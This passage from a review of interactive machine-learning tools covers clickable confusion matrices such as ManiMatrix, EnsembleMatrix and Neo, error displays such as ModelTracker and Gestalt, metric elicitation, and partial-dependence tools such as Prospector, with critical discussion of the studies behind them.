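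The click sets a target state *t* for the cases it concerns. After an up-click on the cell for true class *i* and label *j*, the target for every case of class *i* is 1 for label *j* and 0 for all other labels. After a down-click, the target is the current state with the entry for *j* changed to 0. Direction locks create targets in the same way. For all other cases, the target equals the current state.

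ManiMatrix then tries to increase an objective that measures how closely the states match their targets:

objective = − Σ over cases Σₖ *t*ₖ ln(*t*ₖ / *o*ₖ)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To see how a cost affects the objective, hold the targets fixed and write ln *o*ₖ as −Riskₖ − ln Σₘ exp(−Riskₘ). A small increase in Riskⱼ lowers ln *o*ⱼ by the same amount, but it also shrinks the sum, which raises every ln *o*ₖ by *o*ⱼ times that amount. For one case, the objective therefore changes at the rate *o*ⱼ Σₖ *t*ₖ − *t*ⱼ. Riskⱼ contains Costᵢⱼ multiplied by *p*ᵢ, so the gradient is

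∂objective / ∂Costᵢⱼ = Σ over cases *p*ᵢ (*o*ⱼ Σₖ *t*ₖ − *t*ⱼ)

Suppose all errors cost 1 and a down-click on "cloudy called rainy" affects only the cloudy day from the table. That day's current state is 0.29 for sunny, 0.34 for cloudy and 0.37 for rainy. The target is 0.29, 0.34 and 0, which add up to 0.63. The expression in brackets is then 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23 for "rainy", −0.11 for "sunny" and −0.13 for "cloudy". The costs of the label "rainy" therefore go up and those of the other labels go down, as the user would want.

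But the changes also depend on *p*ᵢ. The model gives "rainy" the highest probability for this day, so the cost that rises most is that of correctly labeling a rainy day. Elkan argues that a correct label should always cost less than an error, but the update does not enforce this. After many clicks, the cost table may produce the counts the user wants without reflecting how bad each error is.

The new costs are the old ones plus the gradient times a step size. ManiMatrix finds the step size by binary search, repeatedly halving a range of values until the count in the clicked cell changes by exactly one. In the example, the cloudy day changes its label at a step size of about 0.76. The rainy day would already have changed at 0.44 if it belonged to the same dataset, so the click would still introduce an error. If no step size changes the count by exactly one, ManiMatrix reports that the request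 is infeasible. The search ignores direction locks, which affect only the gradient.

The other cases, whose targets are unchanged, have no influence on a single step. Their targets add up to one and equal their current states, so the bracket in the gradient is *o*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ = 0. Kapoor and colleagues expected these targets to keep the solution close to the original, but the step size limits the side effects instead. A later click in the opposite direction starts from different costs and may not restore the old matrix, so ManiMatrix has an undo command.

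### The study of ManiMatrix

Kapoor and colleagues tested ManiMatrix with 16 people from a software company, all of whom had worked on at least one machine learning project. For comparison, they built CostMatrix, in which people typed costs into one table, pressed a button and saw the result in a separate confusion matrix. Each person used both programs, with and without coloured feedback, on problems with three and six classes.

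In half the tasks, participants tried to reproduce a given confusion matrix. The researchers made these targets by randomly changing the costs, so participants could reach them. In the other half, participants tried to raise or lower certain cells as far as possible. Participants had two minutes for a small problem and four for a large one.

| Average per task | ManiMatrix | CostMatrix |
|---|---|---|
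| Time (seconds) | 103.7 | 141.8 |
| Quality gain | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Operations | 87.9 | 13.6 |
| Uses of undo | 7.0 | 2.9 |

Quality gain is the improvement towards the goal as a share of all cases. The differences in time and quality were statistically significant. Participants took significantly longer on large problems than on small ones with CostMatrix, but not with ManiMatrix. The time figures probably understate ManiMatrix's advantage, because participants ran out of time twice as often with CostMatrix, and the researchers recorded the time limit whenever that happened.

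Participants used similar strategies with both programs, looking for the cells furthest from the goal and trying to correct those first. With CostMatrix, they knew which cells to penalise but struggled to choose the amounts, especially when they wanted a count to rise. Some used their fingers to keep track of matching cells in the two tables. A few participants stopped using ManiMatrix's direction locks after a couple of trials, but most used at least one often, particularly on the large problems.

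Twelve of the 16 participants said the coloured feedback helped them, and participants rated the programs easier to use with it. But the feedback had no measurable effect on their speed or results. Participants sometimes finished with a worse matrix than one they had reached earlier, as CueFlik's users had done with their image concepts.

The experiment gives good evidence that clicking on counts is easier than typing in costs. It did not compare ManiMatrix with an automatic search for costs that reproduce a target matrix. The experimenters set the participants' goals, so the study could not show whether people know which errors they would accept in their own projects. The tool was meant for researchers with little expertise in machine learning, but all the participants had some experience in it.

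### Would the new costs work on new cases?

ManiMatrix builds its confusion matrix by leave-one-out cross-validation, classifying each case with a model trained on all the others. This uses nearly all the data for training, which helps when examples are scarce, but a straightforward version has to train 1,000 models for 1,000 cases.

Kapoor and colleagues argued that changes made to such a matrix should carry over to new cases, but they did not measure this on separate data. Leave-one-out testing prevents the model from memorising the cases it is tested on, but the user then adjusts the costs to suit those same cases. With 29 effective settings for six classes and almost 90 operations per task, the costs themselves could overfit. The risk is greatest in cells with few cases, where a click may shift a boundary to suit one unusual example.

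Leave-one-out testing also keeps a writer's other digits in the training data, the same weakness that misled Patel's students. A developer could check for both problems by holding the costs fixed and classifying digits from new writers.

Similar controls now exist in commercial software. Reality AI's product manual *Adjust Error Balance* describes a tool in which the user selects an error cell in a confusion matrix and moves a slider to reduce its count, and the other counts change in response. The manual does not mention ManiMatrix, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Users can choose which list of examples to work with, including lists of test data. If they adjust the errors on the test data, they need another set of examples to estimate how the classifier will perform in use.

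### Clicks that change the model

ManiMatrix changes the labels but not the probabilities, so if a cloudy day and a rainy day have identical probabilities, no cost table can give them different labels. A follow-up paper, *Performance and Preferences* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2012), kept the clickable confusion matrix but used it to adjust the model itself.

They worked with kernel classifiers, which score a new case by its similarity to the training examples. One setting, the kernel width, determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a small width, each example influences only its close neighbours, so the boundary between classes can follow random variation in the data. A large width makes the boundary smoother. Another setting, the regularisation constant, penalises complicated models. When the user clicks a cell, the program calculates how each setting affects the leave-one-out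 scores, then adjusts the settings to change that cell by one.

After a down-click in ManiMatrix, the target values add up to less than one, so they are not a probability distribution. The 2012 follow-up corrected this by setting the target for *M* classes to 0 for the unwanted label and 1/(*M* − 1) for each of the others.

Recomputing the scores after every click would be far too slow if the program had to train a new model for each omitted case. For one kind of kernel classifier, regularised least squares, there is a shortcut. Let *y* be the list of training labels, written as numbers, and let *G* be the table of similarities between training examples, with a constant for regularisation added to its diagonal. The score of example *i* under a model trained without it is

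*y*ᵢ − [*G*⁻¹*y*]ᵢ / [*G*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The program inverts one table to get all the scores at once. This was fast enough for interactive use with 3,000 examples on the hardware of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues compared clicking with an automatic grid search, which tries many combinations of the two settings and keeps the one with the best leave-one-out accuracy. They randomly split each of three public datasets ten times, using 60% for training and 40% for testing.

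| Dataset | Test accuracy, clicks | Test accuracy, grid | Seconds, clicks | Seconds, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 92.6% | 91.6% | 38 | 111 |
| Sonar | 86.9% | 86.3% | 20 | 39 |
| Heart | 82.5% | 82.2% | 32 | 54 |

These are held-out results, which the ManiMatrix study lacked. Given the variation between splits, the differences in accuracy are too small to show that clicking produced better models. Clicking was faster, but the grid had 100 values for each setting, or 10,000 combinations, and a coarser grid would have taken less time.

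Kapoor and colleagues also used clicks to choose how much weight to give four measures of image similarity. The resulting classifier recognised ten kinds of object with 86.9% accuracy after an average of about ten clicks, compared with 84.5% and 82.5% for two automatic methods. They suggest that clicking did better because it acted directly on the leave-one-out errors, while the automatic methods optimised a substitute for them.

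The paper describes no participants, so these results cannot show how well an ordinary user would do. The aim in all the measured tests was also only to make as few errors as possible, which a program can pursue without human judgement. The user's preferences matter most when some errors are worse than others, and for that case the paper offers only a demonstration on an artificial problem with three classes.

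### Combining classifiers by comparing their errors

A year before ManiMatrix, several of the same researchers used confusion matrices to help people combine existing models. In *EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009), the user sees a small confusion matrix for each available classifier and a large one for the current combination. Shading replaces the numbers, because a table of numbers for 101 classes would be too hard to read. The program also reorders the classes so that those a classifier often confuses form a visible block.

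Each classifier gives every class a score. EnsembleMatrix multiplies each classifier's scores by its weight, adds them up across classifiers and picks the class with the highest total. To set the weights, the user drags a point inside a polygon that has one classifier at each corner. Placing the point at a corner gives that classifier all the weight, and placing it in the centre weights all classifiers equally. With eight classifiers, a flat polygon covers only a small part of the possible combinations, so each classifier also has a slider.

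The user can also divide the classes into two groups by drawing a vertical line through the large matrix. Each case goes into the group that contains its predicted class. The user can then choose different weights for each group or divide it again. This is useful if, for example, a classifier based on shape is good at telling animals apart while one based on colour is better with flowers. But cases cannot move between groups after the split. If the current combination has put a flower among the animals, no later adjustment to either group can correct the mistake, so it is better to find good weights before dividing.

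The researchers tested EnsembleMatrix on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They used 15 images per class to train eight classifiers and another 15 to test combinations of them. The matrices on screen came from cross-validation on the training images, and participants never saw the test images. Six people took part in the main study, from machine learning researchers to people who had only taken courses in the subject. Five of them tried to build the most accurate combination they could.

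| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single classifiers | about 65% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 72% |
| Boosting applied to their outputs | 73% |
| Weights alone, set by the researchers | 87.3% |
| Five participants, average | 87.8% |
| Best published combination | 87.8% |
| Best participant | 89% |

The five participants spent 10 to 30 minutes on this task, after about 15 minutes of free exploration. Before using the program, they had estimated how long it would take to find out whether their own approach to the problem would work. The two experts said less than an hour, while two of the others said more than two weeks.

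Talbot and colleagues compare the best participant's 89% with the 87.3% they got from weights alone, and conclude that dividing the classes is useful too. But the average participant gained only half a percentage point over weights alone, or about eight of the 1,515 test images. Most of the improvement over a single classifier seems to come from the weights. Dividing the classes can also do harm. One participant divided the classes too many times and, despite having one of the highest accuracies on the training images, did less well on the test images.

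Several participants asked why a program could not do all this automatically. Talbot and colleagues agreed that it could probably do parts of the work, such as searching for the most accurate weights. They argued that a person might still choose better between a narrow peak in accuracy and a slightly lower but broader one, which is more likely to stay accurate on new data. Participants could drag the point around the polygon to see how quickly accuracy fell. An algorithm could measure that too, so the case for human involvement is weaker here than when people disagree about which errors matter.

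Some participants felt they had learned little about the classifiers or the images, even though their combinations worked well. They could see that a classifier confused a block of classes, but seldom why. Each matrix also had its own order of classes, and the order in the large one changed with the weights, so some participants compared cells in the same position without realising that they stood for different classes. A fixed order would make comparison easier but break up the blocks that show each classifier's typical confusions.

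### Working out costs from people's choices

Someone who cannot assign a numerical weight to each kind of error may still be able to say which of two confusion matrices is better. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that infer a person's weights from such choices. With two classes, the weights determine the best threshold, so the algorithm can search for the threshold the person prefers and infer the weights from it.

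In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to repeatedly compare two thresholds for a breast cancer classifier. Flow charts and bar charts showed what would happen to 100 patients under each threshold, and participants chose the one they would prefer their doctor to use. After each round of answers, the program halved the remaining range of thresholds.

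The inferred costs varied widely. One person's choices implied that missing a cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two people's choices implied it was about 31 times as bad. The larger figure is imprecise because, at that end of the scale, a small change in the threshold changes the ratio a lot. Still, a single cost table would not suit everyone. In Kapoor and colleagues' patent, each user can have a separate table.

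In an interview afterwards, all ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. To check the inferred costs, Ali and colleagues had each person make 15 further choices between random pairs. The costs predicted at least 87% of the choices for nine people and 73% for the tenth. These results are hard to judge without a simpler method for comparison, because a rule as crude as "miss fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the choices. At least five of the participants had no background in healthcare, and several wanted to know more about the consequences of each error before choosing.

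The method needs more comparisons when there is more to trade off. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to properties that a confusion matrix leaves out, such as a model's price or speed. In tests with a simulated user whose preferences were perfectly consistent, the algorithm recovered the correct weights almost exactly, but it needed 120 comparisons for two classes and two extra properties, and 200 for three classes and three extra properties.

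## How can a person see which examples a classifier gets wrong, and why?

ManiMatrix and EnsembleMatrix show how many examples a classifier confuses, but not which ones. Error counts also don't show how far off each prediction was or what caused the mistake, which a person needs to know to repair the classifier.

Suppose two junk filters each remove eight of 70 normal messages. One gives all eight a junk score of 0.52, so a slightly higher threshold would keep them. The other gives them 0.99, so no sensible threshold would help. The two filters can still have the same confusion matrix. In the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) made the same point with two models that predict people's income level, a decision tree with 86% accuracy and a support vector machine (another common classifier) with 85%. These accuracies are nearly equal, and they do not show whether the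 models fail on the same people. Developers could open the data in a separate program to find out, but Amershi argued that switching tools disrupts their work and leads to trial and error.

### A box for every example

Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015), in *ModelTracker*, put the performance figures and the examples in a single display for classifiers with two classes. ModelTracker draws a small box for each labelled example, places it along a line according to its prediction score, and colours it by its label. Ten messages might appear in this order:

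| Junk score | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | junk | normal | normal | normal | junk | normal | junk | junk | junk | normal |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes the five messages on the right. Three of them are junk, so precision is 3/5. There are five junk messages in all, so recall is also 3/5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches one more junk message, which raises precision to 4/6 and recall to 4/5. A ModelTracker user can estimate both figures at any threshold by comparing the colours on either side of it.

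The display also separates near misses from severe errors. The messages at 0.45 and 0.55 are close to the threshold, and a small change in the model might correct them. The junk message at 0.03 and the normal one at 0.95 are at the wrong ends of the line. Moving the threshold far enough to correct either one would misclassify every message of the other class.

When the user selects a box, ModelTracker shows the example and highlights its five nearest neighbours, the examples with the most similar features. It also marks outliers, examples unlike the rest, using a cutoff of two standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, a few per cent of ordinary examples fall beyond this cutoff, so the mark is only a reason to look more closely.

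After the user retrains the model, arcs mark the examples whose predictions have changed. For example, if a new feature corrects ten errors and causes ten others, accuracy stays the same, but the arcs mark all 20 examples.

### Three causes of error

Amershi and colleagues distinguish three causes of error, each with its own remedy. One is a wrong label, and the remedy is to correct it. Suppose a classifier identifies web pages about cycling, and someone has mistakenly marked a report on a bicycle race as "not cycling". The classifier gives the page a high score, so its box sits at the far end of the line among boxes of the other colour, and its neighbours are mostly cycling pages.

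A page about motorcycling may also get a high score, even though its label is correct. If the features only count words such as "bike", "ride" and "helmet", the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of page. A group of close neighbours with different labels that a person can easily tell apart is a sign of this problem. The remedy is to add a feature, perhaps a count of the word "engine".

The third cause is too little data. If the training set has only one page about unicycles, the classifier has little basis for judging another. Such a page may show up as an outlier whose nearest neighbours do not resemble it much. The remedy is to find and label more such pages.

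People may need help with the second remedy, because good features are hard to think of. Amershi also described FeatureInsight, a tool for comparing examples of the two classes. Participants who saw visual summaries of the examples created features that led to better classifiers than those created by participants who saw the raw data. Comparing sets of examples instead of pairs helped only when participants also saw the summaries.

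*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) turned the informal list of causes into four formal types and proved that they cover every prediction error.

- A mislabelling error comes from a wrong label in the training set.
- A representation error occurs when no classifier that the algorithm could build from the available features fits all the training labels. Missing features are one reason for this.
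- A learner error occurs when such a classifier exists but the algorithm chooses another, for example because it penalises complicated models.
- A boundary error affects an example outside the training set and disappears when the developer adds that example, correctly labelled, and retrains the model.

Meek treats too little data as a kind of learner error, but it seems to fit better under boundary errors, since adding one example fixes them. A program can test for boundary errors automatically, but the test is not very informative for some algorithms. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier will nearly always get the added example right, because that example is now its own nearest neighbour, even if the classifier learns nothing about similar ones.

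No program can reliably tell wrong labels from missing features. Meek proves this with two training examples that have different labels but that the classifier cannot tell apart. One of the labels may be wrong, or both may be right and the classifier may lack the feature that distinguishes the two examples. The data fit both explanations, so a person has to look at the examples. To reduce the work, Meek suggests showing the person the smallest group of training examples that the algorithm cannot fit. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, this group has at most two more examples than there are features. However large the training set, a person would check at most five examples with three features, or 502 with 500 features. Meek did not test the idea with people.

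### Can a program find the wrong labels?

A program can at least suggest which labels to check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for examples where a model confidently predicted a class other than the given label, much as a ModelTracker user would search the far ends of the line. For each example, they took the probability the model assigned to the given label and subtracted the highest probability of any other class. A message marked "normal" with a junk probability of 0.97 would score 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, which makes its label highly suspect. They used predictions from models that had not trained on the example, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

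Five crowd workers then checked each suspicious example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The results imply that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. But only 51% of the suspicious labels were wrong, so if a developer had changed them all without checking, about half the changes would have been mistakes. The share that were wrong ranged from 15 of 100 in a set of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 in a set of audio clips.

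*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that the method also leaves many wrong labels undetected, particularly when bad labels have already made the classifier worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, found that the same kinds of wrong label occurred throughout the data because nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories. A model trained on those labels learned the mistakes and predicted them with high confidence. ModelTracker would place such examples at the correct end of the line, where they would look like correct predictions.

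Some labels are inconsistent because people change their minds about what a category includes. In an experiment that Amershi described, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81.7% of their second labels matched their first.

### What practitioners did with ModelTracker

Amershi and colleagues analysed how machine learning practitioners used ModelTracker over six months while building real models. The practitioners used it often and at all stages of their work. This suggests that they found the display useful, but it cannot show whether they built better models than they would have with other tools.

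The researchers also ran a controlled experiment on debugging, in which participants preferred ModelTracker to traditional tools. The paper's abstract reports no loss in model performance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that ModelTracker helps people build better classifiers, though it could have missed a modest improvement.

The preference may still matter. If switching tools pushes developers towards trial and error, they could check errors more often with a display they like enough to keep open. As with ManiMatrix, anyone who repairs a model after studying its errors on test data needs new examples to measure the repaired model's performance.

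### Tracing errors through the whole program

Some errors begin before training, for example when a program reads a file incorrectly or miscalculates a feature. *Gestalt* (Patel, Bancroft and colleagues, 2010) is a programming environment that lets developers follow each example from raw data to prediction. The developer writes a script for each step, such as reading data, computing features and training the model. Gestalt keeps the output of every step in one table, so it can show a film review next to its word counts and predicted label.

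In Gestalt, clicking a cell of the confusion matrix shows the examples in it. In one demonstration, a developer wants to know why a gesture recogniser mistakes triangles for rectangles. The developer clicks that cell to see the drawings and finds that several of the supposed triangles are rectangles with the wrong label. *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models* describes a 2026 tool for ecologists that similarly has a confusion matrix, along with separate pages for browsing misclassified and low-confidence images.

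Patel and colleagues tested Gestalt with eight computer science graduate students who had already used machine learning in a project. They had an hour to debug a program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another hour to debug one that recognised 16 pen gestures. Each program contained five planted bugs. In the review program, 600 of the 2,000 reviews had the wrong label, and the code kept only common words such as "the" instead of removing them. The code also tested the model on its own training data. The bugs interacted, so accuracy could rise above the target while some remained.

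Each student used Gestalt for one program and a comparison environment for the other. The comparison environment used the same programming language and could produce the same charts, but students had to write code to connect the raw data with the features and results. A bug counted as found only if the student named its cause.

| Average out of five bugs | Gestalt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 4.25 | 2.88 |
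| Fixed | 3.75 | 2.75 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and all eight students preferred Gestalt. They spent 37.3% of their time analysing data and results with Gestalt, compared with 18.9% in the other environment. The paper reports this difference as significant too, but the test statistic it gives is just below the usual cutoff for significance.

Gestalt may have shown a clear benefit where ModelTracker did not because the two experiments measured different things. A display can help most directly with finding the cause of a fault. A model's final performance also depends on what people do next, and fixing one fault may barely change that performance while others remain. The conditions also suited Gestalt, because the models trained quickly and the students could judge a drawing or a review by looking at it. The students were debugging someone else's code, so the results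 may not apply to developers starting their own projects.

### Many classes and nested classes

ModelTracker can place every example on a single line because, with two classes, the score for one determines the score for the other. A digit recogniser gives each example ten scores, so *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) has a column for each class and places the boxes in it by prediction score. The user can see whether a recogniser that mistakes 3s for 8s does so by a narrow margin or with high confidence.

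In a controlled study, practitioners analysed performance significantly faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. Amershi attributes this result to ModelTracker in a talk that treats the two displays as one project, but the figures appear to come from the Squares study. The result shows that people could read the display well, but not that it helped them build a better classifier.

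With hundreds of classes, there is no longer room to give each one its own column. In *Neo*, Görtler, Hohman and colleagues (2022) returned to the confusion matrix because practitioners already knew how to read it. They surveyed 20 people at Apple who worked on classifiers. Fourteen used confusion matrices to evaluate models, and seven also used them to find patterns in the errors. Nine worked with nested classes, such as apples within fruit within food, and an ordinary matrix cannot show that nesting.

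The survey also revealed a problem with how confusion matrices use colour. In a good model, most examples lie on the diagonal, where the prediction is correct. If darker cells mean larger counts, the diagonal takes up nearly the whole colour scale and the errors all look equally pale, so they become harder to see as the model improves. Neo can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale, or divide each row by its total so that rare classes stand out as much as common ones. The diagonal then shows the recall of each class. Dividing each column by its total shows precision instead. In a model that identifies the parts of a phone screen, text and icons far outnumbered everything else, and only the rescaled matrix showed that the model often confused ticked checkboxes with icons.

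For nested classes, *Neo* treats the matrix as a probability distribution over pairs of true and predicted classes. To collapse lemons and oranges into citrus fruit, it adds up the four cells that involve only those two:

*P*(citrus, citrus) = *P*(lemon, lemon) + *P*(lemon, orange) + *P*(orange, lemon) + *P*(orange, orange)

When similar classes are collapsed into one group, a lemon that the model called an orange counts as correct. The collapsed matrix therefore shows only errors between groups, which are often more serious, and the user can expand a group to see the errors within it. In a model with 1,000 image classes, expanding a broad category of landforms revealed a group of shores where accuracy was 88%, compared with 91% to 99% for most of its neighbours. The model was confusing lakesides and seasides with each other and with sandbars and headlands, which belong to a different group.

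Neo also handles examples with several labels, such as a comment that is both an insult and a threat. The user can look at one label and ignore the others, or look only at the comments that have a particular second label. In a test set of 47,872 Wikipedia comments, a simple classifier caught only about 2,000 of roughly 5,000 mildly toxic ones. Görtler and colleagues conclude that the next step is probably a different type of model, but the matrix alone does not support that conclusion. Toxic comments were rare, so many of the missed ones may have scored just below the threshold, and a lower threshold might have caught them without too many false positives. Other missed comments may have been mislabeled.

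A developer would have to look at the scores and read the comments to tell these cases apart. The paper demonstrates Neo only through worked scenarios like this one, without a controlled experiment. It also leaves previews of the examples in each cell to future work, although Gestalt already had them in 2010.

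## What can be learned by changing an input and watching the prediction?

ModelTracker and Neo show where a classifier goes wrong, but a person still has to guess which properties of an example caused the error. Anyone who can query the classifier can test a guess by changing only one property and seeing how the prediction score changes. This works on any black box. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) therefore argue in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* that developers may not have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

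### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001 as a way of applying this test to a whole dataset. To find a model's partial dependence on glucose at the value 140, a program sets every patient's glucose to 140, leaves all their other features as they are, queries the model for each patient and averages the scores. For *N* patients and any value *v*,

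PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ pred(*x*ᵢ with glucose set to *v*)

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. *Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer's talk on tools for medical data, gives an example with eight imaginary patients. When the program sets everyone's body mass index (BMI) to 30, the model labels seven of the eight as sick, so the curve's height at 30 is 7/8. With 4,000 patients and 20 values, the program must query the model 80,000 times.

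The average can hide what happens to individuals. Suppose a program raises the glucose of four patients from 100 to 140.

| Patient | Risk at 100 | Risk at 140 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Every prediction moved by 0.2 when glucose changed, yet the partial dependence curve is flat, as if the model ignored glucose. Effects can cancel like this when features interact, that is, when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

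### One curve for each case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. For the four patients, an ICE plot would show two rising lines and two falling ones.

To demonstrate the problem, they generated 1,000 cases from the formula

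*Y* = 0.2*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ + 10*X*₂ · [*X*₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each *X* is a random number between −1 and 1. If *X*₃ is negative, *Y* falls by 5 for each unit of *X*₂. Otherwise, *Y* rises by 5. Each situation covers about half the cases, so the two slopes cancel. The partial dependence curve of a model trained on these data showed no meaningful effect of *X*₂, while the ICE curves rose or fell in nearly straight lines. This model predicts a number instead of a class, but the method works in the same way on a classifier's prediction score.

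ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen starting point, so all the curves begin at zero. Patients A and B would then end at +0.2, and C and D at −0.2. Goldstein and colleagues applied this to a model of Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the centred curves spread out by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a reason for the spread. The predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms and to fall where they had fewer.

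If a feature does not interact with any other, all its ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Their average, the partial dependence plot, is then a fair summary of every case, but the plot alone cannot show whether the curves have the same shape.

Thousands of overlapping curves can be hard to read, and a model may have hundreds of features to plot. *PDPilot* (2025) therefore ranks, filters and clusters the plots. In a house price model, for example, a user can select a group of similar curves for basement area and see the corresponding houses highlighted in the plots for other features. Angelini (2023) describes W4SP, another interactive tool for partial dependence, and illustrates its advantages with a case study.

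### Prospector

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presents Prospector, an interactive tool that uses partial dependence. Perer says that reports on medical models usually list the most important features and their weights. A data scientist cannot tell from such a list how particular values of a feature affect the prediction, or use it to test a hypothesis.

Prospector draws the partial dependence curve above a histogram of the values in the data. Krause and colleagues show how this exposed a fault in a model that estimated risk partly from glucose tests. Risk should have risen with glucose, but the curve dipped at the average value. The histogram showed that most patients had this value. Many test results were missing, and the people preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, a common practice called imputation. The average value therefore carried little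 information about a patient's outcome, and the model gave it a low risk.

The fault matters because a patient whose measured glucose is average gets the same low score as an otherwise identical patient with no result. A list of feature weights would show only that glucose is important. Accuracy on held-out data might not reveal the fault either, if those data contained the same imputed values. One possible fix is a feature that records whether the patient was tested.

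Prospector also lets people examine one patient at a time. It lists the patient's features, each with a coloured bar that shows the predicted risk at different values and a circle that marks the current value. When the user drags a circle, the prediction changes at once. If the user chooses a value known to be impossible, the circle snaps back to the last valid value. In Perer's example, a patient with seven recorded diabetes diagnoses, a BMI of 22 and a glucose level of 160 has a score of 0.95. Lowering the BMI to 20 and the glucose to 140 reduces the score to 0.45. Google's What-If Tool later offered similar experiments on single examples.

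Medical records can contain tens of thousands of features, too many to try by hand, so Prospector can also search for the changes that would most alter a prediction. A patent by the same three researchers, IBM's *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, explains such a search. For each feature, the program tries every value that occurs in the database while holding the patient's other features constant. It looks for a small change with a large effect, by maximising

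|pred(*v*) − pred(*v*₀)| · exp(−(*v* − *v*₀)² / 2σ²)

where *v*₀ is the patient's actual value and σ is the feature's standard deviation across patients. The patent's formula also has a constant factor, which makes no difference to which value of a feature wins.

Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.90, and σ is 30.

| New glucose | Predicted risk | Change in risk | Closeness factor | Product |
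|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 130 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Of these three values, the program would suggest 130. Lowering glucose to 100 would reduce the predicted risk further, but it is a much larger change. Because the search varies one feature at a time, it can miss two changes that matter only in combination. The search takes 2,000 queries per patient for 100 features with 20 values each, while trying every pair of changes would take about two million.

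Krause, Perer and Ng evaluated Prospector through a case study of data scientists improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records. Perer reports that five data scientists took part over four months, with data on 4,000 patients, and describes the results as "stories of visualization-driven insights". Such stories can show that a display helped people notice real faults, as with the imputed glucose values, but not how much the tool improved the models or whether the team would have found the same faults without it.

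### Grouping predictions by their reasons

Going through patients one by one is a slow way to learn how a model treats thousands of them. In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) proposed grouping predictions by the features responsible for them. They had previously tried grouping cases by prediction score, but those groups mostly reflected the structure of the data, not how the model made its decisions.

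Their method applies to features that are either present or absent, such as the medications a patient has received. It adapts an algorithm by Martens and Provost that removes features until the predicted label changes. Suppose a model predicts hospital admission for scores above 0.53, and a patient who received vancomycin, furosemide and sodium chloride scores 0.90. Removing vancomycin lowers the score to 0.70, more than removing either of the other two would, so the program removes it first. Removing furosemide as well lowers the score to 0.40 and changes the label to "sent home", so the explanation for this patient is vancomycin and furosemide.

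The original algorithm returns no explanation when the explanation becomes too long, when no single removal changes the score, or when the label never changes. Krause and colleagues wanted an explanation for every patient, so they removed the length limit. When no removal changes the score, their program removes a feature at random and later discards any unnecessary removals. If the label never changes, the explanation consists of all the patient's features. The computation can take several hours even for small datasets, so it has to finish before anyone starts exploring.

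The user begins with a confusion matrix and a histogram of scores, then moves to a list of patient groups, each made up of patients with the same explanation. Each row shows the group's size, how many predictions were wrong, and an odds ratio that compares the group's true outcomes with everyone else's. A ratio near 1 means the group's admission rate is close to that of the other patients. The user can open a group to see each patient's medications.

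### What the hospital team found

The team tested the workflow at NYU Langone Medical Center, where emergency patients who needed admission waited about two hours for a bed. Staff could start preparing a bed earlier if they knew who would need one, so the team tried to predict admission from the first medication orders. The initial dataset covered 398 medications and 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted.

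Some explanations made medical sense. Vancomycin, an antibiotic, pointed to admission, and ibuprofen pointed to going home. The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip, and many of the predictions it explained were wrong. The model predicted admission when patients had received the drip with other drugs, but not when they had received it alone. Doctors use the drip to support many different treatments, so by itself it is a poor predictor of whether a patient will be admitted.

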